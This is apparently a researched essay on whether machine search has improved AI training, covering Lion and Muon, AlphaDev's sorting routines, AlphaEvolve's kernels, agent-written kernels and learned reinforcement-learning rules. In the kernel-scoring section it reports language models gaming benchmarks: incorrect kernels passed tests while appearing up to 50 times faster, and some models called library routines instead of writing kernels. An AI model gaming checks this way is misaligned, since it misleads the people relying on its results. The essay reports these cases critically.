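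Muon has a better claim than Lion to having changed the problem. The theory of Lion covers a family of optimizers in which other functions replace the sign, and *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) places Muon in it. Muon limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix, while Lion limits the individual weights. Muon's condition is stricter, since a matrix that meets it also meets Lion's. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) shows that the solutions an optimizer of this family can reach depend on which measure of size it limits. *LionMuon* (2026) alternates between the two rules so that training can also reach solutions that Muon's condition excludes. Lion has thus helped researchers understand Muon, but people designed Muon, and it departs further from AdamW than Lion does.

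The vision results also have more ordinary explanations. Strong data augmentation cut Lion's lead on ImageNet from 2.0 points to 0.7. Augmentation keeps a model from fitting its training images too closely, and Lion partly has the same effect. Large language models see most of their training text only once or a few times, so overfitting is much less of a problem for them. Wen and colleagues found that training loss and held-out loss followed roughly the same trend for all the optimizers they tested. On JFT, the AdamW run of four million steps came from another paper with its own settings, and a model twice the size reached Lion's accuracy with AdamW, using three to five times the compute. By the sorting questions, Lion's JFT result is a large gain in learning efficiency but not a capability gain.

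Lion takes a different path through training than AdamW, but it has not produced better language models when both are tuned equally. Its remaining advantage for language models is that it needs half as much optimizer memory as AdamW, while requiring at most 5% more data on small models. Muon saves nearly as much memory and needs less data than AdamW, so there is little reason to choose Lion.

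## AlphaDev's sorting routines

In June 2023, a few months after Google presented Lion, DeepMind presented AlphaDev, which also searches for short programs. AlphaDev's programs sort very short lists of numbers, so a handful of tests can prove one correct, whereas the search that produced Lion could evaluate a program only by training a small model with it.

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on lists of three to five numbers. The sorting functions in programming libraries split a long list into smaller and smaller pieces and pass the smallest ones to a special routine, so sorting one long list can call that routine many thousands of times.

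### How AlphaDev builds a program

AlphaDev writes assembly code, in which each line is a single instruction to the processor. A routine that sorts a list of fixed length needs only instructions that copy a value, compare two values, or copy a value only if the last comparison had a certain result (a conditional move). The values are stored in registers, the few slots for data inside the processor.

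As with AlphaTensor, DeepMind turned the search into a single-player game for a version of AlphaZero. The program starts empty, and each move appends one instruction. After each move, the game runs the unfinished program on test lists and gives a reward for correctness and speed. One neural network reads the program so far, and another reads the contents of the registers and memory after each test. AlphaDev uses both to predict which instruction to try next, how correct the finished program will be and how long it will take to run. Training took at most two days.

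For lists of fixed length, AlphaDev could use the number of instructions as a stand-in for speed. Mankowitz and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.98 between instruction count and running time. This correlation does not hold for routines that accept lists of different lengths, because these have to branch, or jump to different instructions depending on the input. For routines that sort up to five numbers, it was −0.68, so longer programs tended to be faster. AlphaDev therefore had to time variable-length programs on real machines. This is slow, so it timed fewer than 0.002% of them and relied on its own predictions for the rest.

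The routines are easy to check for correctness because they only compare numbers with each other, so the values themselves don't matter. Three numbers can be ordered in 13 ways, counting ties, and a routine that handles all 13 can sort any three numbers. There are 4,683 possible orders for six numbers and 47,293 for seven.

To find out what the learning contributed, Mankowitz and colleagues replaced it with a random search, which makes small changes to a program and mostly keeps those that help. Starting from nothing, the random search never found the shortest routines, even after trying as many as 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev never needed more than 12 million. When it started from a good existing routine, the random search matched AlphaDev on all three fixed lengths with less computation. AlphaDev still did better on lists of varying length, where the random search got stuck near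 its starting point.

### The unnecessary copy in the three-element sort

The best human routines for short lists were sorting networks, which compare and swap pairs of numbers in a fixed order. Sorting three numbers takes three compare-and-swap steps, each with four instructions: a copy, a comparison and two conditional moves. Loading the numbers from memory and storing them again takes six more instructions, for a total of 18. AlphaDev found a routine that sorts three numbers with 17 instructions.

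Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, wrote out the full program and marked the instruction that AlphaDev had saved. Suppose that registers P, Q and R start with a, b and c, and that S is a spare. The first step puts the smaller of b and c in S and the larger in R. The second step compares a with R and puts the smaller of the two in Q and the larger in R. R now holds the largest of the three numbers, and P still holds a. The last step has to put the smaller of Q and S in P and the larger in Q:

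1. Copy Q to P.
2. Compare Q with S.
3. If Q ≥ S, copy S to P.
4. If Q < S, copy S to Q.

AlphaDev's routine leaves out line 1. That line could matter only if Q < S, because otherwise line 3 overwrites P. Q holds either a or the larger of b and c, and the larger of b and c can't be less than S, which holds the smaller. So if Q < S, then Q holds a, which P already holds.

For example, with the list 1, 3, 2, S is 2, R is 3, and P and Q are both 1 before the last step. Because Q is less than S, P stays 1 and Q becomes 2, which puts the list in order.

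Mankowitz and colleagues call this the swap move. The old code computes min(A, B, C) when B ≤ C is already certain, so min(A, B) is enough. A similar shortcut, the copy move, saves an instruction in the eight-element sort.

The shortcut depends on how the program treats ties. If line 3 required Q > S, the shortened routine would still sort any three different numbers, but it would turn 2, 1, 1 into 2, 1, 2.

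Compilers, the programs that translate ordinary code into assembly, miss this saving. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) explains that the usual methods for removing copies don't reason about minima and maxima. It also explains that the saving is worth little because a modern processor copies between registers by relabeling them. The copy instruction therefore uses no arithmetic unit, though it still takes up cache space and decoding capacity.

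AlphaDev's routine for sorting five numbers has 42 instructions, compared with 46 in the human version, but its routine for four numbers only matched the human 28. Its routine for lists of up to four numbers has a new structure. The human version checks the length and then calls a separate sorting network for each case. AlphaDev's version sorts the first three numbers of any list longer than two, and then inserts the fourth if there is one. When AlphaDev optimized for measured running time, its routines for lists of varying length took 4–6% less time than the human ones.

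### Why 70% shrinks to 1.7%

DeepMind's engineers translated the routines for three, four and five numbers into C++ and tested them inside libc++, the C++ standard library of the open-source compiler project LLVM. The table shows the change in sorting time that Mankowitz and colleagues measured on two types of processor.

| Length of list | 32-bit integers, Intel Skylake | 32-bit integers, ARMv8 | Floating-point numbers, Intel Skylake |
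|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −55% | −51% | −61% |
| 4 | −64% | −58% | −69% |
| 5 | −71% | −61% | −71% |
| 16 | −9.1% | −4.6% | +2.1% |
| 1,024 | −2.8% | −2.6% | +0.5% |
| 262,144 | −1.0% | −1.7% | +1.2% |

DeepMind announced speed gains of up to 70% for short lists and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 numbers. The 1.7% figure matches the result for integers on the ARM chip. Across three processors and three types of number, sorting lists of that length took between 2.8% less time and 1.2% more.

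The gain shrinks for longer lists because the new routines speed up only the sorting of the smallest pieces. To reach those pieces, the library splits the list repeatedly, and each round goes through nearly all the elements. On the Intel chip, sorting integers originally took 10.5 nanoseconds per element for a list of 16 and 61.4 for a list of 262,144. The new routines saved roughly one nanosecond per element in both cases.

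The instructions that AlphaDev saved also explain little of the large gains on short lists. The old library code used branches. A processor predicts which way a branch will go, and with numbers in random order it is often wrong and has to throw away work. Sorting networks built from conditional moves avoid this, and people knew about them long before AlphaDev. For four numbers, AlphaDev's routine is no shorter than the human network, yet the new code still cut the time by 64% on the Intel chip, so most of the gain must come from removing the branches.

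Ullrich and Hack's measurements support this. In their test of three-element sorts, a version with ordinary branches took 27.7 milliseconds and AlphaDev's took 6.7. A simple hand-written C++ version, which the compiler turned into conditional moves, took 6.6.

### Adoption in LLVM and the hashing routine

The new routines went into libc++ on April 8, 2022 (Klauser, 2022, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*), more than a year before the paper came out. According to the LLVM patch summary, reinforcement learning produced the routines, which were meant to replace the old ones for integers. Mankowitz and colleagues call this the first change to these routines in over a decade and estimate that computers run them trillions of times a day.

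The library contains C++ rather than AlphaDev's assembly, so the compiler chooses the final instructions. For sorting five numbers, DeepMind used a 43-instruction routine instead of the 42-instruction one because the longer one translated into faster C++. *Refactor `__cond_swap` and `__partially_sorted_swap`* (Ashouri, March 2024) proposed a small rewrite of the library code that would remove one copy instruction from the compiled three-element sort on x86 processors.

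A human contributor made a much larger difference to the speed of sorting long lists. In spring 2022, *Modify std::sort* (nilayvaish, 2022) changed how the same library splits lists of numbers and reported up to 50% better performance. Splitting takes most of the time on long lists, so there was far more time to save by improving it.

AlphaDev also worked on hashing, which turns a key such as a user name into a number that a program uses to find the matching data. Mankowitz and Michi (2023) reported in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* that a new hash function for keys of 9 to 16 bytes was 30% faster. Google released it in Abseil, its open-source C++ library. Hashing has no single correct answer to test against, and any search for a faster function has to balance speed against collisions, in which two keys get the same number.

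On a third task, AlphaDev roughly tripled the speed of decoding single numbers in Google's Protocol Buffers data format. The format stores a number in one or more bytes, and the top bit of each byte indicates whether another byte follows. The usual code tests that bit with one instruction and clears it with another. AlphaDev found a single add instruction that clears the bit and records in a processor flag whether it had been set. This seems more inventive than the saving in the three-element sort, because it uses a side effect of arithmetic instead of dropping a redundant step.

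### Shorter and faster routines from other people

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that a brute-force search of more than three days had proved that a three-element sort needs at least 17 instructions. Within two months, Neri published two counterexamples in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023). One has 14 instructions and uses a loop. The other has 15 instructions and no branches, and looks up each number's final position in a small table. Neri also wrote a plain C++ version. AlphaDev's routine took 6–29% longer than this version, depending on the compiler and processor. He did not claim that the C++ code was original, since someone had very likely written the same code before.

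Ullrich and Hack later confirmed that AlphaDev had found the minimum length for programs that use only copies, comparisons and conditional moves. Neri's shorter programs use other instructions, so the original claim by Mankowitz and colleagues was wrong as worded, though it holds for the instructions AlphaDev could use.

mimicry's *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023), a company report, took Neri's second idea further. Engineers decided to compute where each number belongs instead of swapping pairs, and a search tool then filled in the details. With instructions that handle several numbers at once, their four-element sort needed 12 instructions and took 1.1 nanoseconds, compared with 2.6 for AlphaDev's. In Ullrich and Hack's tests, mimicry's four-element routine also beat AlphaDev's, by a smaller margin, but its three-element routine was slower.

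Ullrich and Hack's own search provides the most direct evidence of how hard the discovery was. They used a classical method that builds programs step by step, discards those that behave the same as earlier ones, and favors those that have brought the test lists closer to sorted order.

| Numbers to sort | Ullrich and Hack, one ordinary computer | AlphaDev | DeepMind's random search from an existing routine |
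|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | 6 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes | 0.6 seconds |
| 5 | 11 minutes | About 17.5 hours | About 6 hours |

Ullrich and Hack also found 5,602 three-element routines as short as AlphaDev's. The slowest took almost twice as long as the fastest, and AlphaDev's ranked 1,494th among all the routines they timed. Some of the 5,602 may fail on lists with repeated numbers, because they were tested only on lists without repeats. The faulty version that turns 2, 1, 1 into 2, 1, 2 would pass that test. This doesn't affect the proof of the minimum length, since a routine that sorts every list also sorts lists without repeats.

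The choice of instructions mattered more than finding the best of these routines. Ullrich and Hack built the ordinary human-designed sorting network from instructions that compute a minimum or maximum directly. It took 5.3 milliseconds, compared with 5.8 milliseconds for the fastest routine that used conditional moves.

The problem is still hard. Most of the general-purpose solvers that Ullrich and Hack tried failed even with three numbers, and all failed with four. Their method succeeded because they had tailored it to sorting. AlphaDev needed less tailoring, though DeepMind's researchers had also given it rules that excluded pointless moves. Its achievement was to find these routines without starting from a human program. Anyone who started from the human version could easily have found the three-element routine by having a computer look for something to remove.

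How much the routines help also depends on the program around them. In *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance*, Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025) added AlphaDev's routines to a textbook quicksort and made it 1.5 times as fast on lists that were already in order. But when Justine tested the routines in a quicksort that already used a simple method for short pieces, they slowed it from 275 to 255 megabytes per second.

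### What faster sorting is worth in a training run

AlphaDev's faster sorting routines return the same sorted lists, so they only speed up execution. Its new hash function assigns different numbers to keys, but programs that use it still find the same data.

AlphaDev's routines do very little to speed up AI training. Nearly all the operations in a training run are matrix multiplications on GPUs or TPUs, while the sorting routines run on CPUs, which mostly prepare the data and coordinate the work. Nobody seems to have published how much of a run's time goes to sorting. If it were as much as 1%, and all of it involved long lists, a 1.7% gain would shorten the run by 0.017%. By the loss curve from the first section, using the saved time for more training would lower the reducible loss by less than 0.001%.

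Mankowitz and Michi acknowledged that working in assembly becomes limiting as programs grow, and said DeepMind was exploring how AlphaDev could optimize code directly in languages such as C++.

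## AlphaEvolve's kernels and other faster training code

AlphaDev built its programs one assembly instruction at a time, which limited it to very short ones. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, can rewrite hundreds of lines of ordinary source code because language models propose the changes. Besides the 4 × 4 scheme with 48 multiplications, it produced a faster kernel for training Google's Gemini models. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so Gemini helped speed up its own training.

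### A loop of edits and tests

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a search that needs two things from its user. One is a complete program, which can be very crude, with markers around the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The other is an evaluation function, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats one cycle:

1. Pick a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, and a few others as inspiration.
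2. Put them into a prompt with their scores, instructions and any background the user has supplied.
3. Ask a language model for changes to the parent, in the form of passages to find and passages to put in their place.
4. Apply the changes and run the evaluation function on the new program.
5. Store the program and its scores in the database.

The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many proposals quickly, while the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied fewer but better ones. A search needs thousands of proposals, whereas FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system of this kind, needed millions and could change only a single function of 10 to 20 lines.

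If the database kept only the highest scorers, it would soon fill up with variants of one program. AlphaEvolve avoids this partly by using MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by their features and keeps the best of each kind. *KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in a similar system from Intel that writes kernels. The system rates each kernel from 0 to 3 on how it uses memory, how far it departs from the original algorithm and how its parallel parts coordinate. It keeps the best kernel for each of the 64 possible combinations of ratings, so a slow kernel with an unusual use of memory can survive until a later edit makes it fast.

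Novikov and colleagues also tried giving the language model the same starting program every time, with no database of earlier attempts. The results were clearly worse on both of their test problems.

### Why the score has to come from a machine

Language models often write code that looks right but is wrong, and nobody could check thousands of candidates by hand. AlphaEvolve filters out mistakes by running the code, so it works only where a computer can score a solution. Novikov and colleagues call this requirement its main limitation. The requirement rules out, for example, most problems that need laboratory experiments.

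Writing a good evaluation function can be hard even in mathematics. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

Speed is much easier to score. A computer can run a kernel in a fraction of a second and compare its output with the original's. In KernelFoundry, a kernel that doesn't compile scores 0, and one that compiles but gives wrong results scores 0.1. A correct kernel scores between 0.5 and 1, depending on its speed.

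Even this kind of score can mislead. Wiedemann and colleagues cite earlier work in which incorrect kernels passed the tests and appeared to be up to 50 times faster. Du, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Smith*, found that language models sometimes called an existing library routine instead of writing a kernel, so they added a check for this. Running times also varied randomly, and in an evolutionary search a lucky timing can preserve a worse kernel that later candidates build on. They reduced the variation to within 1% by repeating measurements and taking other precautions.

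### What AlphaEvolve improved at Google

Novikov and colleagues report four results from Google's own computing systems.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | What it improved on | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication kernel for training Gemini | Rule designed by experts | Kernel 23% faster, training time 1% shorter |
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines | Rule already in use | 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered |
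| Attention kernel for running a model | Code already optimized by a compiler | Kernel 32% faster |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Highly optimized human design | Unnecessary bits removed |

The Gemini result concerns tiling, the way a kernel divides a large matrix product into blocks. If a kernel computes the output in blocks of 128 × 128, it uses each number it loads 128 times. Blocks of 256 × 256 halve the memory traffic, but they may not fit into the chip's fast memory. They also waste work when the matrix doesn't divide evenly into blocks. A matrix with 300 rows needs two blocks of 256, and the second is mostly empty. The best block size depends on the matrices, the chip and the operations around the product, so engineers either search for it separately for each matrix size or write a general rule for choosing it.

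AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the kernel's block sizes by timing candidates on real TPUs. The team collected the matrix sizes that the kernel's users needed, then used half for the search and half to test the result. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the experts' rule. Since AlphaEvolve could change only the block sizes, the kernel still computes the same product, up to rounding, so only execution speed improved.

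The scheduling rule is short enough to write out. Google's system Borg assigns jobs to machines, and a machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if most of its processor is idle. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a new job would use, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine a score of

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favors machines on which the job uses up both resources in proportion. Suppose that a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free scores −2.5. One with 4 cores and 64 gigabytes free scores −4.9, because the job would take half of its free cores and leave most of its memory without enough cores to use it. The team developed the rule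 in a simulator, and measurements after deployment confirmed the 0.7%. All kinds of computing at Google benefit from this, including AI training.

The attention result has less to do with training, because the kernel belonged to a model that was already trained and in use. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the speedup as up to 32.5% without mentioning this. AlphaEvolve also made the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and processes its outputs 15% faster. The team tested every change on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

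The circuit result was the least valuable. Novikov and colleagues describe the new circuit as functionally equivalent to the old one, and the software that turns such designs into chip layouts had independently found the same saving. AlphaEvolve found the saving earlier in the design process, but the finished chip would probably have had it anyway.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, and that another circuit it proposed had gone into the next generation of the chips. The paper gives no figure for the saving. AlphaEvolve also took two days, instead of months, to develop better rules for what to keep in fast memory, and it cut unnecessary writes in Google's Spanner database by 20%. Outside Google, the software company Schrödinger used it to train and run its molecular models about four times as fast. That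 speedup is far larger than any AlphaEvolve achieved for Gemini, possibly because experts had worked less on the original code.

### How much one kernel can save

The gap between the 23% gain for the kernel and the 1% gain for the whole run follows from a rule known as Amdahl's law. If a kernel takes up a share p of a training run and becomes s times as fast, the run becomes shorter by

p(1 − 1/s)

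If "23% faster" means a speedup of s = 1.23, the kernel takes about 19% less time, and p must be about 5.3% for this to shorten the run by 1%. If it instead means that the kernel takes 23% less time, p is 4.3%. Either way, the kernel took up about 5% of the run, so reducing its time to zero would have shortened the run by only about 5%.

| Kernel's share of the run | 1.23 times as fast | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | No time at all |
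|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 4.7% | 12.5% | 22.5% | 25% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 25% | 45% | 50% |

A share of 5% is surprisingly small for matrix multiplication, so other kernels probably handle most of Gemini's matrix products. The 23% speedup is also an average over matrix sizes, and the sizes that take the most training time may have gained less. If they gained only 10%, the kernel's share would be 11%.

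Each repeat of the speedup would save less time. After the first, the kernel takes up only 4.4% of the run, so a second speedup of the same size would save 0.8%. To shorten the run by 10%, AlphaEvolve would have to find equally large speedups for kernels that together take up more than half of it.

The chip's peak speed also limits the gains. If a run uses 40% of its chips' peak speed, rearranging the same operations can make it at most 2.5 times as fast. A lab that has already tuned its code well therefore has less to gain.

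Based on the loss curves in the first section, using the saved 1% for more training would lower Gemini's reducible loss by between 0.05% and 0.1%, which is too small to notice in the model's answers. On a training run that costs $500 million, though, a 1% saving is $5 million.

### Anthropic's test of faster training code

Anthropic tests how much each new Claude model can speed up a whole training program instead of a single kernel. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4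 times as fast.

This is a huge improvement in less than a year, and the comparison between models is fair because the task stayed the same. The comparison with people is less complete because it covers at most one working day of a person's work, and someone with a week might get much further.

Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a speedup for real training, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. The original code in this case left a lot. If Claude's version does the same arithmetic at the same precision, the original used at most 2% of the machine's maximum speed. Google's engineers had spent months tuning kernels like the one AlphaEvolve improved, so a 23% gain on that kernel may have been harder to find than a many-fold speedup of the code Claude was given.

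Anthropic doesn't describe the correctness checks, so it is unclear whether Claude is also allowed to change how the small model learns. If the checks compare the loss or the weights with those of the original program at every step, a different optimizer would fail them. If they require only a certain final loss, Claude could switch to a better optimizer or learning rate and finish in fewer steps, and part of the 52-fold gain would come from more efficient learning. Anthropic describes the skill as optimizing steps within a clearly defined experiment, which suggests that most of the gain comes from faster execution. The result is strong evidence that Claude can write fast code, but it provides no evidence that Claude has found a better way to train models.

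### Teams of agents that write kernels

Other researchers have used language models to compete with the best human-written kernels. In *Evolving Agent Teams*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) worked on the attention operation that DeepSeek-V3 performs when it generates text. They compared their results with the kernel in FlashInfer, a widely used library written by human experts, on 47 workloads taken from real use.

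A single agent, Claude Code, got stuck at about half of FlashInfer's speed. The fastest matrix instructions on Nvidia's H100 chip are difficult to use correctly. After several failures, the agent switched to easier instructions and used the rest of its budget to tune the inferior design. OpenAI's Codex reached only 28% of FlashInfer's speed.

Cao and colleagues therefore added a supervisor, also a language model, which reorganizes a team of agents whenever progress stops. Early on, it detected that an agent had stopped using the fast instructions, so it created a second agent to block any change that didn't use them. The next kernel was less than half as fast as the one before, but it was the first correct one with the right design. Later, the supervisor found that three teams in a row had not followed a useful recommendation because it was buried in an earlier team's report. It created an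 agent to combine all the findings into one plan, which every later team had to read. That recommendation led to the next big improvement.

With the same budget as the single agent, the teams reached 74% of FlashInfer's speed. With a larger budget, their kernel averaged 1.21 times FlashInfer's speed. It was faster on 36 of the 47 workloads and up to 14% slower on the others.

The average speedup of 1.21 times includes the time FlashInfer spends planning how to divide the work, which it does at the start and again only when the workload changes. The agents' kernel ran at 0.96 times the speed of FlashInfer's execution stage alone, so its lead comes from the planning time. The gain is real because users do have to wait for the planning, but the experts' attention code is still slightly faster.

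For an operation called Gated DeltaNet, the agents' kernel was 4.06 times as fast as FlashInfer's on average but slower on 37 of 100 workloads. Small inputs raised the average because FlashInfer's preparation for them takes longer than the calculation.

The agents did better on newer operations. With Anthropic's 5.5 models, they wrote kernels for Kimi Delta Attention, another alternative to standard attention. These kernels were 3.01 times as fast as the existing production code on an AMD chip and 3.44 times as fast on an Nvidia chip. Each result comes from a single run. Experts have had less time to tune these newer operations, which may explain part of the difference.

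Most of this work speeds up the use of trained models. It helps with training mainly during reinforcement learning, when a model generates much of the text it learns from. An exception is a kernel that multiplies matrices spread over several GPUs and adds up the results. Labs also need this operation to train large models. The agents' version was 1.56 times as fast as Nvidia's standard libraries, but a human-written system, ThunderKittens, had already reached 1.54 times.

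Some machine-written kernels have gone into public software. Du and colleagues trained a language model to make good single edits within an evolutionary search. The developers of SGLang and LMDeploy, two programs for running language models, accepted code it produced.

### Did Gemini improve itself?

Novikov and colleagues describe the faster kernel as a novel case of Gemini optimizing its own training process. This is accurate, and it could lead readers to expect that a better Gemini will find better kernels, which will produce a better Gemini.

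There is strong evidence that better models write faster code. AlphaEvolve gets better results when it uses better language models, and Claude rose from 3 to 52 in Anthropic's test. But there is little evidence that faster kernels produce noticeably better models. A 1% saving in training time lowers the loss by far too little to make Gemini better at writing kernels. If every new generation of Gemini cut training time by another 1%, the tenth would train in 9.6% less time. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say each round of the feedback loop takes months.

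The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Tuning the Gemini kernel used to take engineers months and now takes days of automated experiments. How much this speeds up AI development depends on what else slows it down. At Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80% of new code by May 2026, human review of that code became the bottleneck.

*excerpts and notes on mythos model card* offers some evidence about whether AI assistance had led to better models by early 2026. It quotes the document that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and had confirmed with the people involved that they made the advances without significant help from AI. Early claims that Mythos Preview had itself made major research contributions also did not hold up. The models available during the research behind those gains were weaker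 than later ones, so this is only weak evidence about the end of 2026.

Gemini has made its own training cheaper without getting better at learning. Even a much larger speedup would not change what it learns.

### The same search can change how a model learns

AlphaEvolve can change more than kernels. If the user marks the loss function or the optimizer as open to change, the language models will edit those too. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the language model edits a program that trains an image classifier. It adds layers to the network and replaces Adam with AdamW, with the comment that AdamW is generally the better choice. This changes how the classifier learns, but the idea comes directly from human practice.

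AlphaEvolve found the scheme with 48 multiplications by improving a program that searches for such schemes. The program starts from random numbers and adjusts them by gradient descent until they describe a correct way to multiply matrices. Over 15 rounds of edits, AlphaEvolve replaced Adam with AdamW, added random noise to the updates and rewrote the loss. Because the search needed exact values, the new loss penalizes numbers far from a whole or half number, and the penalty grows during the run. A version of AlphaEvolve that could edit only the loss did worse.

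These are changes to a learning method, and they led to a result that people had sought for decades. But the program adjusts only 2,304 numbers for a scheme of this size and has no data to generalize from, so the new loss and the added noise may not help train a language model.

Some of the results from 2026 involve ordinary neural networks. According to Google DeepMind, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformers while also improving its quality. A faster kernel can't improve quality unless the company also trains for longer, so AlphaEvolve may have changed the model or its training method. Another network, which calculates how to run an electricity grid, used to find a workable solution in 14% of cases and now finds one in over 88%. This looks like a capability gain, but DeepMind doesn't say what AlphaEvolve changed or how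 hard people had tried to improve the original network. Without those details, readers can't tell whether AlphaEvolve found a new learning method or searched thoroughly for better settings.

Such searches have concentrated on kernels mainly because kernels take little computing to test. Timing 5,000 of them takes a few hours. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing on each candidate. On an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, 100 hours allows about 1.4 × 10^20 operations, roughly enough to train the first section's billion-weight model once. Testing 5,000 optimizers or losses this way would take half a million GPU-hours and would still try each at only one, fairly small, model size.

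## Learning rules and training objectives found by machine

The loss determines which changes to a model's weights count as improvements, and the optimizer uses that information to update the weights. A search that can rewrite the loss therefore has more influence over what a model learns than one that can rewrite only the optimizer. When a language model learns from text, there is little to invent in the loss, because the correct next token is known. There is much more to invent in reinforcement learning, where machine searches for learning rules have made the most progress.

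### Value functions and bootstrapping

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives rewards. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training should produce a policy that earns as much reward as possible. The agent is never told which action would have been right, and a reward may arrive hundreds of steps after the action that earned it.

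Most algorithms deal with this by training a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a given situation, counting later rewards for slightly less. They usually train it by bootstrapping, which means correcting one estimate using a later one. Suppose an agent estimates a value of 5 for its current position, then receives a reward of 1 and reaches a position with an estimated value of 6. If each step of delay reduces a reward's worth by 1%, the better estimate for the first position is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, so the agent raises its 5 towards 6.94. This method, called temporal-difference learning, lets the agent learn before the game is over.

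### Machines that found old ideas again

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a machine could come up with something like a value function by itself. Their rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), has the agent output its policy and 30 other numbers with no assigned meaning. An LSTM reads the agent's recent steps backwards. For each step, it computes how much more or less likely the chosen action should become and what the 30 numbers should have been. The LSTM receives the rewards and the agent's outputs but not what is on the screen, so the same rule can be applied to any game.

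The researchers meta-trained the LSTM on toy problems. In some, the agent collected objects on a small grid. In others, its first action determined a reward that came only at the end of the episode. Agents updated their weights every 20 steps, but episodes could last up to 2,000, so a good rule had to make the 30 numbers carry information about the distant future.

The numbers came to resemble a value function. They were high near rewards, and the high values spread to neighboring squares. From these numbers, a small network could calculate the true values almost as accurately as temporal-difference learning could. It was more accurate for values that count rewards less far ahead. When Oh and colleagues gave the LSTM an ordinary value function, so that it had to learn only how to change the policy, it did much worse on the toy problems.

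Researchers designed LPG so that the LSTM's inputs included the agent's 30 numbers for the next situation, which is the information that bootstrapping needs. Training determined what to predict and how to use the predictions, but the researchers had already connected each prediction to the next.

The rule also worked on Atari games, which are far more complex than anything in its meta-training. Agents trained with it beat human scores on 14 of them, but overall it performed worse than A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm.

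A year later, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues at Google searched for a written formula instead. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) describes their evolutionary search over losses with up to 20 operations, which tried about 20,000 losses in three days on 300 processors. Starting from random formulas and using two simple control tasks, the search found exactly the loss for temporal-difference learning. With only one task, balancing a pole on a cart, it found the same loss without the discount for later rewards. The building blocks included a value network and an operation that picks the largest of several values, so the search had to combine known parts correctly.

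When the search started from DQN, DeepMind's well-known algorithm for Atari games, it found a small improvement. DQN estimates a value Q for each action and minimizes δ², where δ is the difference between Q and the bootstrapped target. The new loss, DQNReg, is

δ² + 0.1Q

DQN tends to overestimate because its target uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which is often too high. The extra term pushes all the estimates down, to well below the true values, but the agents still do better. This is possible because an agent only needs to rank its actions correctly.

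DQNReg scored higher than DQN and two other hand-designed algorithms on all four Atari games reported. On Road Runner, it scored 65,516 points, against 44,127 for the best of the others. Four games are a small sample, and the other algorithms' scores came from earlier papers. Co-Reyes and colleagues also point out that researchers had already designed several remedies for overestimation.

These results did not achieve the larger aim of finding whole algorithms with little built-in structure. In 2022, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* described attempts to do this as unsuccessful so far, and its own search was limited to one function within a known family of algorithms. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, still noted a severe lack of comparisons between the different ways of searching.

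### DiscoRL

DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at DeepMind, published in Nature in 2025) is a much larger version of LPG. As in LPG, the agent makes predictions with no assigned meaning, some about the current situation and some about each possible action. A meta-network processes a short stretch of the agent's experience in reverse order and produces a target for the policy and for each prediction. The agent then adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets.

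The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. DeepMind meta-trained it on a large population of agents, each in its own environment, by backpropagating through a limited number of the agents' updates at a time.

DeepMind produced two rules this way. It used 57 Atari games to produce Disco57, and added the environments of two other benchmarks, ProcGen and DMLab-30, to produce Disco103.

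*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a detailed summary of the Nature paper, reports that Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, more than any published hand-designed rule in the comparison. This score is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. On the usual Atari scale, 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. Disco57 also took less time than MuZero, a strong DeepMind agent that plans ahead.

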